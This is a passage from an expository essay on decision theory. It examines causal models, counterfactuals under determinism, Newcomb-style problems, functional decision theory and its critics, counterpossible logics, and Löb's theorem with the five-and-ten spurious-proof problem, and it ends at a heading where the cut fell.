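If we observe the student attending in the counterfactual world, the probability of passing is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.04) = 0.2. We can't infer from this what would happen if someone forced the student to attend, because students who choose to attend may also study more at home. To answer that question, Park and colleagues add a separate description of the effects of interventions.

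In Newcomb's problem, observing the agent take one box gives the evidential answer about the opaque box, and forcing her to take it gives the causal one. The framework can represent both answers, but it doesn't determine which one she should use to decide.

It also can't determine how much the actual and counterfactual worlds should share. Suppose a fair coin actually lands heads. Park and colleagues allow a model in which the counterfactual toss is independent, so it lands heads with probability 1/2, and another in which it always matches the actual toss. Before the actual result is known, both models give heads a probability of 1/2 in each world, so no record of actual tosses could distinguish them. The usual judgment about Morgenbesser's declined bet relies on the second model.

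### The differences side by side

The table compares rankings of consistent worlds without ties with the two kinds of causal model that have unique solutions.

| | Closest worlds | Recursive causal models | Causal models with loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does reversibility hold? | Not always | Always | Always |
| Can they contain a nontrivial cycle? | No | No | Yes, with three or more variables |
| Does some ordering always fit? | Yes | Yes | No |
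| Can an antecedent contain "or"? | Yes | Only with an extra rule | Only with an extra rule |
| Can a supposed change alter its own causes? | Yes, if the ranking allows it | No, under an intervention | Only causes that are also effects |

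## What can be held fixed if the past and the laws determine the choice?

Laws of nature are deterministic when any two worlds that obey them and are in the same state at one time are in the same state at all times. If our laws are deterministic, the distant past and the laws determine what an agent will do, so no possible world has the same past, the same unbroken laws and a different choice. To suppose that the agent chose differently, we must therefore suppose that the past was different or that a law was broken. The same alternatives arise in a causal model, where backtracking changes the background and keeps the laws, while an intervention keeps the background and breaks one of the laws.

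Gallow, in *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*, starts from two claims about such an agent:

- Had she chosen differently, nothing would have violated the laws of nature.
- Had she chosen differently, the universe would still have begun in the same state.

Both claims seem true, because her choice influences neither the laws nor the beginning of the universe. But they conflict if we also accept that when Q and R would both be true under some supposition, so would anything they together make necessary. The same initial state and unbroken laws together make every actual truth necessary, including what she chose. So if she had chosen differently, she would have chosen as she actually did.

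Standard closest-world theories imply this principle, because whatever Q and R make necessary is true in every possible world where Q and R are true. On these theories, one of the two claims must therefore be false, unless nothing would have been different if she had chosen differently. In that case, all her options would have the same expected utility.

### A small miracle or a different past

Lewis denies the claim about the laws. As with Nixon's button, his closest world matches ours until shortly before the choice, when a small violation of our laws occurs. It then follows our laws again. Philosophers call this violation a miracle, but McNamara explains in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism* that the other world has similar laws that permit it.

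Cian Dorr denies the claim about the past. On his view, the closest world where the agent chooses differently obeys our laws at all times. Its history before the choice looks like ours on a large scale, but its microscopic details differ all the way back.

Dorr argues against miracles with an example that McNamara recounts. Frank, a philosopher of physics, has spent his career defending a true deterministic law. On Lewis's account, if someone had put a glass of water on Frank's lectern, a miracle would have occurred and the law would have been false, so Frank's whole career would have rested on a mistake. This sounds absurd, but the alternative, that the universe would have begun differently, also sounds odd.

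### Betting on the laws and the past

Arif Ahmed used this puzzle to argue against causal decision theory. In his examples, the agent bets on the facts that her choice seems to change. Gallow adapts them into bets with these payoffs:

| | X is true | X is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet for X | $10 | $0 |
| Bet against X | $1 | $11 |

Suppose first that X is the claim that nothing ever breaks the laws. The agent is certain that X is true and that the laws are deterministic. It seems obvious that she should bet on X and collect $10.

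Suppose we use small miracles to evaluate her options. If she in fact bets for X, she gets $10, but if she had bet against it, there would have been a miracle and she would have won $11. If she in fact bets against X, she gets $1, but if she had bet for it, a miracle would have left her with nothing. Let p be her probability that she will bet for X. The expected utilities are:

U(for) = 10p + 0(1 − p) = 10p

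U(against) = 11p + 1(1 − p) = 10p + 1

Betting against X is $1 better for every value of p, so causal decision theory recommends that she bet against X even though she is certain of it. If the past changes instead, no miracle occurs whichever bet she takes, and the theory correctly recommends betting for X.

Now let X be the claim that the universe began in a particular state c, and suppose she is certain of this too. Small miracles don't change the initial state, so reasoning with them now leads her to the right bet. Changing the past instead makes X false in the world where she takes the other bet, and betting against X again has a $1 advantage.

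In a third version, X is the claim that the universe began in state c *and* nothing ever breaks the laws. Both methods make this claim false in the world where the agent takes the bet they actually left untaken.

| What X claims | Advice with small miracles | Advice with a changed past |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing breaks the laws | Bet against | Bet for |
| The universe began in state c | Bet for | Bet against |
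| Both | Bet against | Bet against |

### Keeping both the past and the laws

Gallow accepts both original claims and rejects the principle that brings them into conflict. On this account, a causal counterfactual is true if a correct causal model supports it. The model for the bet on the laws has three variables: which bet she takes, whether a miracle occurs, and how much she wins. Her winnings depend on the other two. No arrow runs from the bet to the miracle, so if we change her bet, there is still no miracle, and she wins $1 instead of $10. The model for the bet on state c replaces the miracle with the initial state. Causal decision theory then recommends betting for X in both cases.

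Since anyone can write down a model that gives the answer they want, Gallow also has to explain what makes a model correct. For models with one equation, there are three conditions:

- The variables must be distinct, which requires at least that every combination of their values be possible.
- The equation must hold in all nearby worlds where its inputs take their various values.
- No input may influence another. One variable influences another if, perhaps together with further variables, it fixes the other's value in all nearby worlds, and different settings give different values.

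By this test, her bet does not influence whether a miracle occurs. Suppose nearby worlds contain small miracles. She then makes the same bet in the actual world, which has no miracle, and in slightly different worlds that have one, so her bet does not determine whether a miracle occurs. If nearby worlds have different pasts instead, none of them contains a miracle, whichever bet she makes. A similar argument shows that she does not influence the initial state.

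The argument requires other worlds to count as nearby even when what we suppose is actually true. Gallow therefore gives up strong centering for nearby worlds, although the resulting counterfactuals still satisfy it.

For the bet on both claims together, a model with variables for her bet, the laws and the initial state would violate the first condition, because the laws and state c allow only one bet. The account therefore does not determine whether the past or the laws would have been different if she had bet differently, so she gets no definite advice from causal decision theory.

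Gallow replies that it is unclear what she should do, because she may control the combination of the past and the laws even if she controls neither separately. In an example from Thomas McKay and David Johnson, she could toss a coin but doesn't. She can't make it land heads or make it land tails, but she controls whether it lands either way, since she could toss it. This shows that such combinations exist, but not that the past and the laws are one of them. She also still has to pick a bet, even if it is unclear which one she should pick.

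Another way to keep both the past and the laws is to allow impossible worlds. *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* suggests this as one repair. The world of the untaken bet can then have our past, obey our laws and still contain a different choice. Like the worlds in Garrabrant's theorem, it need not contain everything its sentences imply.

### Matching the facts that the choice does not affect

In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment proposes a new decision rule. Kment's main principle, Fixity, is that if an agent is certain that something is an unaffected fact, she should remain certain of it when she supposes that she takes any of her options. An unaffected fact is one that is distinct from her options and is not an effect of her decision. Unless causes can work backwards in time, these facts include the laws and the whole past.

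The *real value* of an option is the value of its outcome in possible worlds where she takes it and all the unaffected facts are as they actually are. If the past and the laws rule out an option, there is no such world, and the option has no real value. Lewis would turn to the most similar world instead. Kment has her calculate the expected real value on the assumption that it exists:

U(a) = E[real value of a | a is compatible with the unaffected facts]

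Suppose the agent is certain of X but does not know which bet the past and the laws determine. To evaluate betting against X, she assumes that the past and the laws allow that bet. She is still certain of X, so betting against it is worth $1, while betting for it is worth $10. Under the rule, she should therefore bet for X in all three versions of X.

Kment shows that the rule is a mixture of evidential and causal decision theory. Let M mean that option a is compatible with the unaffected facts, and D that these facts determine whether she takes it. Then:

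U(a) = P(D | M) × (evidential value of a, given D) + P(not D | M) × (causal value of a, given not D)

In Newcomb's problem, the agent should therefore take one box if she is certain that the past and the laws determine her choice, and both boxes if she is certain that they don't. The change is abrupt. In the earlier case, the predictor is 99% reliable and she thinks the opaque box is equally likely to be full or empty. If she is certain that the past and the laws give one of her options a chance of 0.9999 but don't determine her choice, taking both boxes is better by $1,000. If she becomes certain that they do determine it, taking one box is better by $979,000.

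Kment replies that the jump is unsurprising, because the probabilities that matter also jump. Once she is certain of determinism, assuming that she *could* take one box amounts to assuming that she *will*, which is strong evidence that the box is full. This explains the jump, but anyone who finds the jump implausible can take it as a reason to reject the rule.

The rule can even recommend denying a law that the agent thinks is probably true. In another of Kment's examples, she has to assert or deny a deterministic law L, and she only wants to say something true. She considers three possibilities:

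| Possibility | Probability | Which options are compatible with the past and the laws? |
|---|---|---|
| L is true and she will deny it | 0.6 | Only denying L |
| L is true and she will assert it | 0.1 | Only asserting L |
| L is false and her choice is undetermined | 0.3 | Both |

Given that she could assert L, the probability that L is true is 0.1 / 0.4 = 1/4. Given that she could deny L, the probability that L is false is 0.3 / 0.9 = 1/3. Under Kment's rule, she should therefore deny L, although she is 70% confident that L is true. Kment finds this result plausible on reflection.

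The rule also depends on what she knows about her own choice. If she is certain that the past and the laws determine that she will bet for X, she gives probability zero to their being compatible with betting against X. The expected value of betting against X is then undefined, for the same reason that the evidential formula gives no value for an option the agent is sure she won't take.

### Leaving most of the past out of the model

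In an example from *Decision-making under determinism*, a scientist has strong evidence for deterministic laws L and for a claim P about the early universe. Together, L and P entail that she will lower her arm. Lowering it signals that she accepts both claims, and raising it signals that she rejects their conjunction. Intuitively, she should lower it. But in every possible world where she raises it, L or P is false, so her rejection is correct. If she evaluates each option by the worlds where she takes it, raising her arm looks better, even according to evidential decision theory.

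An interventionist can avoid this result because a causal model does not have to describe a whole world. The model needs only the agent's act, whether L and P are both true, and whether her signal is true. If we set the act to "raise", L and P remain true, so the signal is false. The same approach favours betting for X in all three versions of Gallow's bet. The past may determine the agent's act, but the model omits the details that determine it, so we never have to combine those details with a different act.

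Stern, in *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice*, treats each option as an intervention, in which a cause from outside the model sets the act. Unless the agent already has evidence about what she will do, this cause gives her information only about the act and its effects. McNamara makes a related proposal that doesn't use interventions. The agent holds fixed only the background facts that matter in the context, because holding fixed every fact outside her influence would make some of her options impossible.

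One objection is that the model hides the contradiction. *Decision-making under determinism* asks what else would be true if the scientist raised her arm. If L and P would both still be true, they would entail that she lowered it. The interventionist can decline to combine these answers, but then the description of the outcome is incomplete, and it is unclear how the scientist should value that outcome if she cares about more than the signal.

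It is also debatable whether she should regard her choice as an intervention. Stern argues that the agent should be certain she is not intervening in some versions of Newcomb's problem, and unsure in others. Determinism alone does not settle this, because a small causal model may leave out the causes of her act.

The choice of variables creates a more serious problem, which shows up in a bet closer to Ahmed's original. Let H be a claim about the distant past. If L is true, then H determines that the agent takes a modest bet, and the falsity of H determines that she takes a generous one. She is almost certain of L. McNamara gives these payoffs:

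| | H is true | H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Modest bet | $1 | −$10 |
| Generous bet | $10 | −$1 |

If we hold H fixed, the generous bet is $9 better either way. But if L is true, she can take the generous bet only if H is false, so she loses $1. She can take the modest bet only if H is true, so she wins $1. We can therefore describe the same situation with different columns:

| | L is true | L is false, H is true | L is false, H is false |
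|---|---|---|---|
| Modest bet | $1 | $1 | −$10 |
| Generous bet | −$1 | $10 | −$1 |

If the three columns have probabilities 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the modest bet is worth $0.89 and the generous bet −$0.89. Both tables use only facts outside her influence, yet they lead to opposite advice. McNamara concludes that the context does not always determine which world is most similar, and that causal decision theory needs a further rule for such cases.

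An interventionist could insist on including H in the model, because it helps determine the payoff. On that model, she should take the generous bet, which she is almost certain to lose. Adam Elga, in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, thinks causal decision theorists are under some pressure to accept this conclusion, since the argument for the generous bet has the same form as the argument for taking both boxes. McNamara considers the generous bet self-undermining.

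Gallow's conditions appear to give different answers depending on which worlds are nearby. If the nearby worlds contain small miracles, H stays the same whichever bet she takes, so the generous bet is better. If they have changed pasts instead, H is true in every nearby world where she takes the modest bet and false in every nearby world where she takes the generous one. Her choice then counts as influencing the distant past, which the account was meant to avoid. If she is certain of L, Kment's rule recommends the modest bet, because she expects to win $1 with it and lose $1 with the generous one.

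## Should the agent vary its act or the output of its algorithm?

So far, supposing a different choice has meant supposing a different physical act. But if an algorithm produces the act, we also have to decide whether to suppose that the algorithm's output is different. Functional decision theory (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) changes the output and everything that depends on it. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) summarizes this as an instruction to intervene on your algorithm rather than your action.

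### Putting the output in the graph

The theory treats the agent's algorithm as a mathematical function that takes in her beliefs, values and observations and returns an act. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has an accurate model of this function, so the graph has two paths from the output to the payoff:

- output → act → payoff
- output → prediction → opaque box → payoff

Write do(X = x) for an intervention that sets X to x. The two theories then use the same formula with different interventions:

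Causal: U(a) = Σ P(s | do(act = a)) · u(a, s)

Functional: U(a) = Σ P(s | do(output = a)) · u(a, s)

Setting the act leaves the prediction alone, as before, but setting the output changes both the act and the prediction. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, and p is the probability that the opaque box is full, the results are:

| Intervene on | Box is full if she takes one | Box is full if she takes both | Value of one box | Value of both |
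|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act | p | p | p × $1,000,000 | p × $1,000,000 + $1,000 |
| Output | 0.99 | 0.01 | $990,000 | $11,000 |

The agent's model has to contain a variable for the output of the calculation she is carrying out. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that this is harmless. A program can contain an accurate description of itself, and it can have a name for its output before computing it.

### A prisoner's dilemma against a copy

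An agent and her exact copy sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. The table shows the agent's payoffs, and the copy's are symmetric.

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent defects | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

These are the payoffs of Newcomb's problem, with the copy's choice in place of the prediction. If the agent intervenes on her own act, the copy's choice stays fixed, so defecting pays $1,000 more whatever the copy does. If she intervenes on the output of their shared algorithm, both cooperate or both defect, so she compares $1,000,000 with $1,000. Two causal agents therefore both defect and get $1,000 each, while two functional agents both cooperate and get $1,000,000 each.

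Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the causal agent imagines something absurd, namely that her act changes while the output of her function stays the same. They compare this to imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 although the sum is still 7336. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz denies that causal decision theorists have to imagine this, because when they suppose that she takes one box, they can also suppose that her decision function outputs "one box". But if her function is a fixed piece of mathematics, what they suppose is impossible too, unless they suppose that she is running a different function.

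### Which correlations should the agent keep?

Evidential decision theory gives the same advice in both problems. The two theories give different advice when something correlates with the agent's act but does not depend on her algorithm's output.

Suppose her house may have termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A perfect predictor knows whether it does, and sends her a letter in exactly two cases: there are no termites and she will respond by paying the predictor $1,000, or there are termites and she will refuse to pay. She receives the letter, which explains all this. Paying would be excellent evidence that there are no termites, so an evidential agent pays. But the termites don't depend on the output of her algorithm. If their probability is t, then:

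U(pay) = −$1,000,000t − $1,000

U(refuse) = −$1,000,000t

A functional agent therefore refuses to pay, and so does a causal agent, but they disagree about what would have happened if they had paid. If the house does have termites, the causal agent, who intervenes on the act, concludes that the letter would still have come and the perfect predictor would have been wrong. The functional agent, who intervenes on the algorithm's output, concludes that the predictor would have foreseen the payment and sent no letter.

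An example from Arif Ahmed gives the strongest reason to change the prediction along with the act. Death tells you it is coming for you tomorrow. It has already predicted whether you will be in Damascus or Aleppo, and it is never wrong about such choices. Survival is worth $1,000 to you, and you survive only if you and Death are in different cities. For $1 you can buy a coin whose result even Death cannot predict, and use it to choose the city.

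If q is the probability that Death is in Damascus, then under the causal formula staying there is worth (1 − q) × $1,000 and going to Aleppo is worth q × $1,000. One of these is always at least $500, while the coin is worth $499. A causal agent therefore turns down an even chance of survival, although she is certain to die without it. Intervening on the output of her algorithm instead gives each city a value of $0 and the coin a value of $499.

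Levinstein and Soares find it hard to believe that even committed causal decision theorists would refuse the coin. Schwarz replies that most of them do not think their theory goes wrong in cases like this. The causal advice is hard to accept because it conflicts with what the agent believes about her chances. But an evidential agent also buys the coin, so the example does not show that an agent needs to suppose anything mathematically impossible.

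### The price of changing the output

An agent needs a counterpossible, a counterfactual with an impossible antecedent, to suppose that a fixed function has a different output. Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a satisfactory account of counterpossibles the main drawback of their theory compared with causal decision theory. They assume that the agent already has a graph of everything that depends on her output, and they do not define what it means to suppose a false mathematical sentence.

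They also consider avoiding the problem by having the agent suppose that she uses some other function f. But the predictor has studied her actual function, d. To keep the prediction accurate, she would have to suppose that the predictor expects d to behave like f, and she would again need to know what follows if d had a different output.

Yudkowsky and Soares know of no method for discovering the graph's dependencies from observation and experiment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) has the modeller supply them as explicit assumptions, specifying which functional relations between agents are allowed and how likely each is. The agents then use these probabilities to evaluate a change in their own behaviour.

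Yudkowsky and Soares defend the theory by pointing out that mathematicians reason about unproved conjectures, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. This comparison helps only until the agent has worked out its own output. After that, the agent knows that every other output is impossible, whereas a mathematician exploring a conjecture does not know that it is false.

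### Three accounts of counterpossibles

On Stalnaker's and Lewis's accounts, every counterpossible (a conditional whose antecedent is impossible) is true. Huang and Wen (2026), in *Stratified Counterpossible Logic*, show why this seems wrong. If Hobbes had squared the circle, which is impossible, we would have been surprised, but it seems false that sick children in Afghanistan would have recovered. Kocurek sorts the theories that allow for this difference into three groups.

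The first group adds impossible worlds to the ordering and picks the closest worlds where the antecedent holds, which is an optimal construction. In a well-known 1997 version, Daniel Nolan proposed that every possible world is closer to the actual world than any impossible one, so an antecedent that could be true never leads to an impossible world.

Theories in the second group, such as functional decision theory, use a causal graph that includes mathematical facts as points. Garrabrant's theorem suggests that the choice between the two groups matters less than one might expect, because whenever an ordering meets the theorem's conditions, some loop-free graph fits the same counterfactuals. With either group, someone must still decide what else changes when the algorithm's output changes.

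Kocurek and Ethan Jerzak take a third approach, without impossible worlds. To evaluate a counterfactual that supposes 6288 + 1048 is 3159, we look for another interpretation of the symbols on which that sentence is true, and check whether the consequent is also true on that interpretation. More exactly, we consider pairs of an interpretation and a possible world. This is an optimal construction if we rank the pairs and choose the best, but Kocurek provides no ranking and lets context determine which interpretations are reasonable. He and Jerzak showed that, for a simple language with counterfactuals, shifting interpretations gives the same logic as impossible worlds.

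#### Layers of impossibility

Huang and Wen's logic distinguishes between kinds of impossibility. It has three layers of worlds:

- **Metaphysically possible worlds**, including the actual one.
- **Worlds that obey classical logic but are metaphysically impossible**, such as one where gold has atomic number 50. We can still reason normally about such a world and conclude, for example, that gold would be a metal.
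- **Anti-logical worlds**, where the truth of a complex sentence need not follow from the truth of its parts. Such a world can contain "A" without containing "A or B".

For each antecedent, a selection function returns a set of worlds that contain it. If the antecedent is metaphysically possible, all the selected worlds are too. If it is only logically possible, they all obey classical logic. An extended system also requires the set to be non-empty, so that no counterpossible is true merely because there are no worlds to check. Huang and Wen prove that the axioms of each system yield exactly its valid inferences, and that a mechanical procedure can test whether a sentence is valid.

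A false sentence about a program's output could belong to the middle layer. It contradicts arithmetic, but it can hold in a world that obeys classical logic if some axiom of arithmetic fails there. If the agent wants to keep all the axioms, she needs an anti-logical world. The logic does not determine which of these worlds is right, because the selection function is part of the model. The basic system also lacks a counterpart to Stalnaker's fourth condition, so it allows nontrivial cycles that neither the optimal nor the causal construction could produce.

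### Can the agent avoid the impossible supposition?

Kocurek's first argument is that most agents can read "my algorithm" as whichever algorithm they run, so they don't need counterpossibles. Kocurek thinks this reading still favours taking one box in Newcomb's problem. Schwarz similarly asks why the agent should not simply suppose that she is the kind of agent who takes one box.

The exception is an agent who is certain that she runs a particular function F, and would still run F whatever its output. Kocurek calls this assumption Counterfactual Robustness. It conflicts with Nolan's ordering. "Whichever algorithm I run outputs 'one box'" could be true, so on that ordering the closest worlds where it is true are possible ones. If F actually outputs "two boxes", it does so in those worlds too, and the agent must be running a different function there. But if she would still be running F, the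 closest worlds are impossible even though the antecedent is possible. Huang and Wen's logic also rules this out, provided that mathematical truths hold in every metaphysically possible world. Such an agent therefore needs a different ordering.

Without Counterfactual Robustness, the two readings can differ on what the agent should do. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine calculators that humans and aliens built independently on opposite sides of the universe. Similarly, suppose an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against an alien that happens to run the same function. On the possible reading, she should defect, because the alien would still have run its actual algorithm if she had run a different one. On the impossible reading, she should cooperate, because both players would have acted differently if the function had a different output. If her opponent is instead a copy made from her own code,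 the readings agree, because a different original would have produced a different copy.

### Are there still probabilities after an impossible supposition?

Schwarz raises two formal objections to supposing the impossible. The first comes from proofs by contradiction, in which mathematicians suppose, for example, that there is a largest prime and accept whatever follows, including contradictions. If an agent reasons this way from the supposition that its algorithm has an output it does not have, everything follows, including that the opaque box is both full and empty. MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, similarly argues that if a simple sum had a different answer, either all of mathematics would be different or every sentence would be true, and the laws of physics could hardly stay the same. This is a legitimate way to use an impossible supposition, but the Hobbes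 example suggests that it is not the only one, since we can reject the claim about the children without denying that a contradiction implies everything.

The second objection concerns probability. When the agent supposes the false sentence O, "F outputs 'one box'", she gives it probability 1. If she also remains certain of the axioms of arithmetic, she must give "not O" probability 1, because the axioms imply it and whatever follows from certainties must itself be certain. But the probabilities of O and "not O" must add up to 1, so these assignments are inconsistent.

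Kocurek's second argument is that this confuses two uses of "not". One belongs to the agent's language and can appear in the sentences of an impossible world. The other belongs to the theorist who describes the worlds from outside. Suppose that after imaging on O, every world with positive probability contains both O and "not O":

| Claim about the world | Probability |
|---|---|
| It contains O | 1 |
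| It contains "not O" | 1 |
| It does not contain O | 0 |

The laws of probability require only the first and third rows to add up to 1, and they do. The agent can therefore use the expected utility formula, as long as each world contains exactly one payoff. The reply does not guarantee this, so the agent still needs a rule that selects such worlds.

### What depends on the output?

Schwarz also asks whether supposing a different output for one problem should change the algorithm's outputs for other problems. If supposing a different answer in Newcomb's problem can change the answer in an unrelated problem, the agent might take one box because of benefits in a situation she isn't facing.

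The same question arises for predictors. MacAskill notes that most of them would not run anything like the agent's algorithm. One might base its prediction on whether the agent is Scottish or English, because Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. Functional decision theory then seems to treat the correlation as merely statistical and recommend both boxes, although the case for one box was supposed to motivate the theory. Its defenders accept this result. *Cheating Death in Damascus* describes a predictor that looks only at eye colour, and concludes that the agent should take both boxes. This is consistent, since the prediction would be the same whatever her algorithm did, but the theory therefore doesn't support everyone who wants to take one box.

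MacAskill then imagines a simple physical process that correlates with people's choices and gradually becomes more like a predictor. At some point, a tiny change in the process must switch the theory's advice from taking both boxes to taking one. In a comment on MacAskill's post, Abram Demski replies that every theory based on expected utility has such switching points, because a tiny change in value can make a different act best. This answers the objection if dependence comes in degrees. But if a process either runs the algorithm or does not, a tiny change could make the probability that the box is full jump, and Demski's reply fails. Levinstein and Soares acknowledge that the theory needs an account of similarity between algorithms, which they do not have.

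There may be no fact about which algorithm a physical object runs. MacAskill compares an ordinary calculator with a foreign one that displays a minus sign exactly when ours does not. The foreign calculator gives the negative of each answer if the minus sign has its usual meaning there, but does the same sums as ours if the convention is reversed. Demski thinks we need facts about computation anyway, for example to explain which organisms can suffer, but agrees that a good account must not find every algorithm in every object. Without such an account, the graph for functional decision theory is partly a matter of interpretation.

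### Should she ignore what she can see?

Changing the output can also change what the agent has already observed. In MacAskill's example, the agent must choose between two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn her to death if she takes it, and Right is empty but costs $100. A predictor simulated her and put the bomb in Left if it predicted that she would take Right, and otherwise put nothing in it. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases. According to a note, it predicted Right, and she can see the bomb.

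According to MacAskill, functional decision theory tells her to take Left. If her algorithm's output in this situation were "Left", the simulation would almost certainly have produced the same output, and there would be no bomb. MacAskill objects that an agent who knows the payoff of each act should take the one with the higher payoff.

Demski replies that we should judge the agent's choice by the probabilities before the prediction. By this standard, an agent whose algorithm takes Left dies with probability 10⁻²⁴, while one whose algorithm takes Right almost always pays $100. Left is therefore better unless death is worse for her than losing $10²⁶. Demski compares the agent who sees the bomb to a gambler who regrets a good bet after losing it. But the gambler can no longer change the bet, whereas the agent can still take Right and live.

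Schwarz makes the same objection with a blackmail case. Someone threatens to ruin you by revealing a secret unless you pay $1. On functional decision theory, you should refuse, because a blackmailer who could foresee your refusal would probably have left you alone. Schwarz answers that you *are* being blackmailed and can no longer avoid it. The example also shows why the antecedent has to be about your algorithm's output. In the world where that output is "refuse", there is probably no blackmail, so you never actually refuse. If the antecedent were "I refuse", that world would violate the first basic condition on C.

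Yudkowsky and Soares reply that agents who refuse get richer overall, because blackmailers rarely target them. Schwarz agrees that such agents often do better on average, but not always. Suppose having children would make you miserable, and your father, who used functional decision theory, faced the same choice. If the theory recommended not having children, you would probably not exist, so it recommends having them and being miserable. A causal agent in your position would not have children and would have a better life.

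MacAskill suggests evaluating acts and dispositions separately. Defecting may be the right act in a prisoner's dilemma even if it is better to be a cooperative person, for instance because others can tell what you are like. Demski objects that agents who follow causal decision theory would often switch to functional decision theory if they could choose a procedure for later problems, while agents who follow functional decision theory would keep it.

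Schwarz instead proposes building a causal agent who cares about others. Suppose she values her copy's money as much as her own. If the copy cooperates, cooperating is worth $2,000,000 to her and defecting is worth $1,001,000. If the copy defects, cooperating is worth $1,001,000 and defecting is worth $2,000. She therefore cooperates without supposing that her algorithm has a different output, but she still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

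## What goes wrong when the agent can prove things about its own choice?

Functional decision theory assumes that someone has already listed what depends on the agent's output. A program that knows its own source code and has a complete description of its environment could try to work this out itself, by searching for proofs. The simplest rule is that q would follow from p if PA proves "p implies q". As a counterfactual function, this is

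C(p) = all sentences q such that PA proves p → q.

Soares and Fallenstein point out one advantage, which is that nobody has to find the agent's copies in the environment. If a predictor runs the agent's code, a proof about the payoff can use that fact, even if the predictor's version is written differently.

The weakness is that "p implies q" in ordinary logic means only that p is false or q is true. If PA refutes p, it proves "p implies q" for every q, so C(p) contains every sentence. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of a program that always outputs "Low", where the outputs "High", "Med" and "Low" are worth 3, 2 and 1. PA refutes "the program outputs 'Med'", so it proves both that outputting "Med" would yield 3 and that it would yield 1.

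This program doesn't deliberate, so unsurprisingly PA can prove what it will do. But a theorem about proofs can also lead an agent that does deliberate to prove that it won't take one of its options.

### Löb's theorem

Martin Löb proved in 1955 that, for any sentence φ:

If PA proves "if PA proves φ, then φ", then PA proves φ.

If PA proves only true sentences, as nearly all mathematicians assume, then the sentence "if PA proves φ, then φ" is true for every φ. By Löb's theorem, however, PA proves that sentence only when it also proves φ. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that if φ is a contradiction, this becomes Gödel's result that PA cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent.

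We can also derive Löb's theorem from Gödel's result, which applies to extensions of PA too. Suppose PA proves "if PA proves φ, then φ", and add "not φ" to PA as an axiom. The extended system proves that PA does not prove φ. If PA does not prove φ, adding "not φ" cannot cause a contradiction. The extended system therefore proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's result it is inconsistent. Since adding "not φ" to PA leads to a contradiction, PA proves φ.

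Löb's theorem matters for agents that act on proofs, because a proof that such an agent will do something can be what makes the agent do it. *Math for AI safety* describes a case where this helps. FairBot is a program that cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma if PA proves that its opponent will cooperate. If PA proved that FairBot cooperates with a copy of itself, each copy would find the proof and cooperate. PA can prove this conditional from the source code, so by Löb's theorem it proves that the copies cooperate, and they do.

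### The five-and-ten problem

An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and wants as much money as possible. A is the value of the bill it takes, and U is the money it gets. The environment is a program that sets U equal to A. The agent has an oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether PA proves a given sentence, so it doesn't have to search endlessly for proofs.

For each bill, the agent tries the payoffs $0, $5 and $10 in some fixed order and notes the first one that PA proves would follow from taking that bill. It then takes the bill with the higher noted payoff, or the $10 bill if they are equal. Suppose it tries $5 first for the $5 bill and $0 first for the $10 bill. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, gives an argument that runs as follows for this agent:

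1. PA proves "A = 5 → U = 5" from the environment's code. The agent tries this payoff first, so it notes $5 for the $5 bill.
2. Suppose PA proves "A = 5".
3. Then PA proves "A ≠ 10", because the agent takes only one bill.
4. So PA proves "A = 10 → U = 0", because a refuted antecedent implies everything.
5. The agent tries $0 first for the $10 bill, so it notes $0.
6. Since $5 is more than $0, the agent takes the $5 bill, and A = 5.
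7. PA can verify steps 1 to 6. It therefore proves "if PA proves 'A = 5', then A = 5".
8. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A = 5".

PA proves only true sentences, so the agent takes the $5. "A = 10 → U = 0" is a spurious counterfactual. It is true as a material conditional, but only because the agent doesn't take the $10. PA also proves "A = 10 → U = 10", but the agent stops searching before it reaches that sentence.

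The same argument doesn't show that the agent takes $10. If PA proved "A = 10", the agent would still note $5 for the $5 bill. It would note either $0 or $10 for the other bill, and PA cannot rule out $0. To rule it out, PA would have to prove that some sentence has no proof, which would amount to proving its own consistency, since an inconsistent system proves everything.

#### How much depends on the search?

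*Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* objects that an agent won't necessarily act on a proof just because the proof exists, since it might first find another proof that leads it to do something else. The argument would then work only for an agent built to look for one particular sentence, and that agent's failure would be less interesting.

The objection is right that the argument needs facts about the search. Steps 1 and 5 both use the order in which the agent tries payoffs, and Benson-Tilsen notes that the corresponding steps cannot always be carried out. But the agent above simply asks what each bill would yield, and only the order of its questions is unusual. It was not built to look for a spurious sentence. Benson-Tilsen proves a general theorem that predicts such an agent's choice from the true payoffs and the first payoff it tries for each action. For two bills, the theorem implies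 that the agent takes the $5 bill exactly when it first tries $0 for the $10 bill and a payoff above $0 for the $5 bill, and otherwise takes the $10 bill.

An unlucky order is not the only danger. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* describes an agent that receives proofs from a separate program. If it receives a valid proof that some action is best, it takes that action. The program searches only for a proof of this sentence:

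If the agent takes action 1, it gets $5, and if it does anything else, it gets at most $5.

Any other action would pay $10. But if the sentence is provable, the program finds the proof, the agent takes action 1 and gets $5, and the sentence is true. By Löb's theorem, the sentence is therefore provable, and the agent gets $5. The agent checks the proof and finds no error, because the proof is valid. Whoever chooses which valid proofs the agent sees can control what it does.

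The problem doesn't require an oracle either. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) uses a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length to analyze a program that cooperates if it finds a proof, no longer than k, that its opponent cooperates. Two copies of this program cooperate once k is large enough. An agent with a long but finite proof search can be misled by a spurious counterfactual in the same way.

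### Taking any action it proves it will not take

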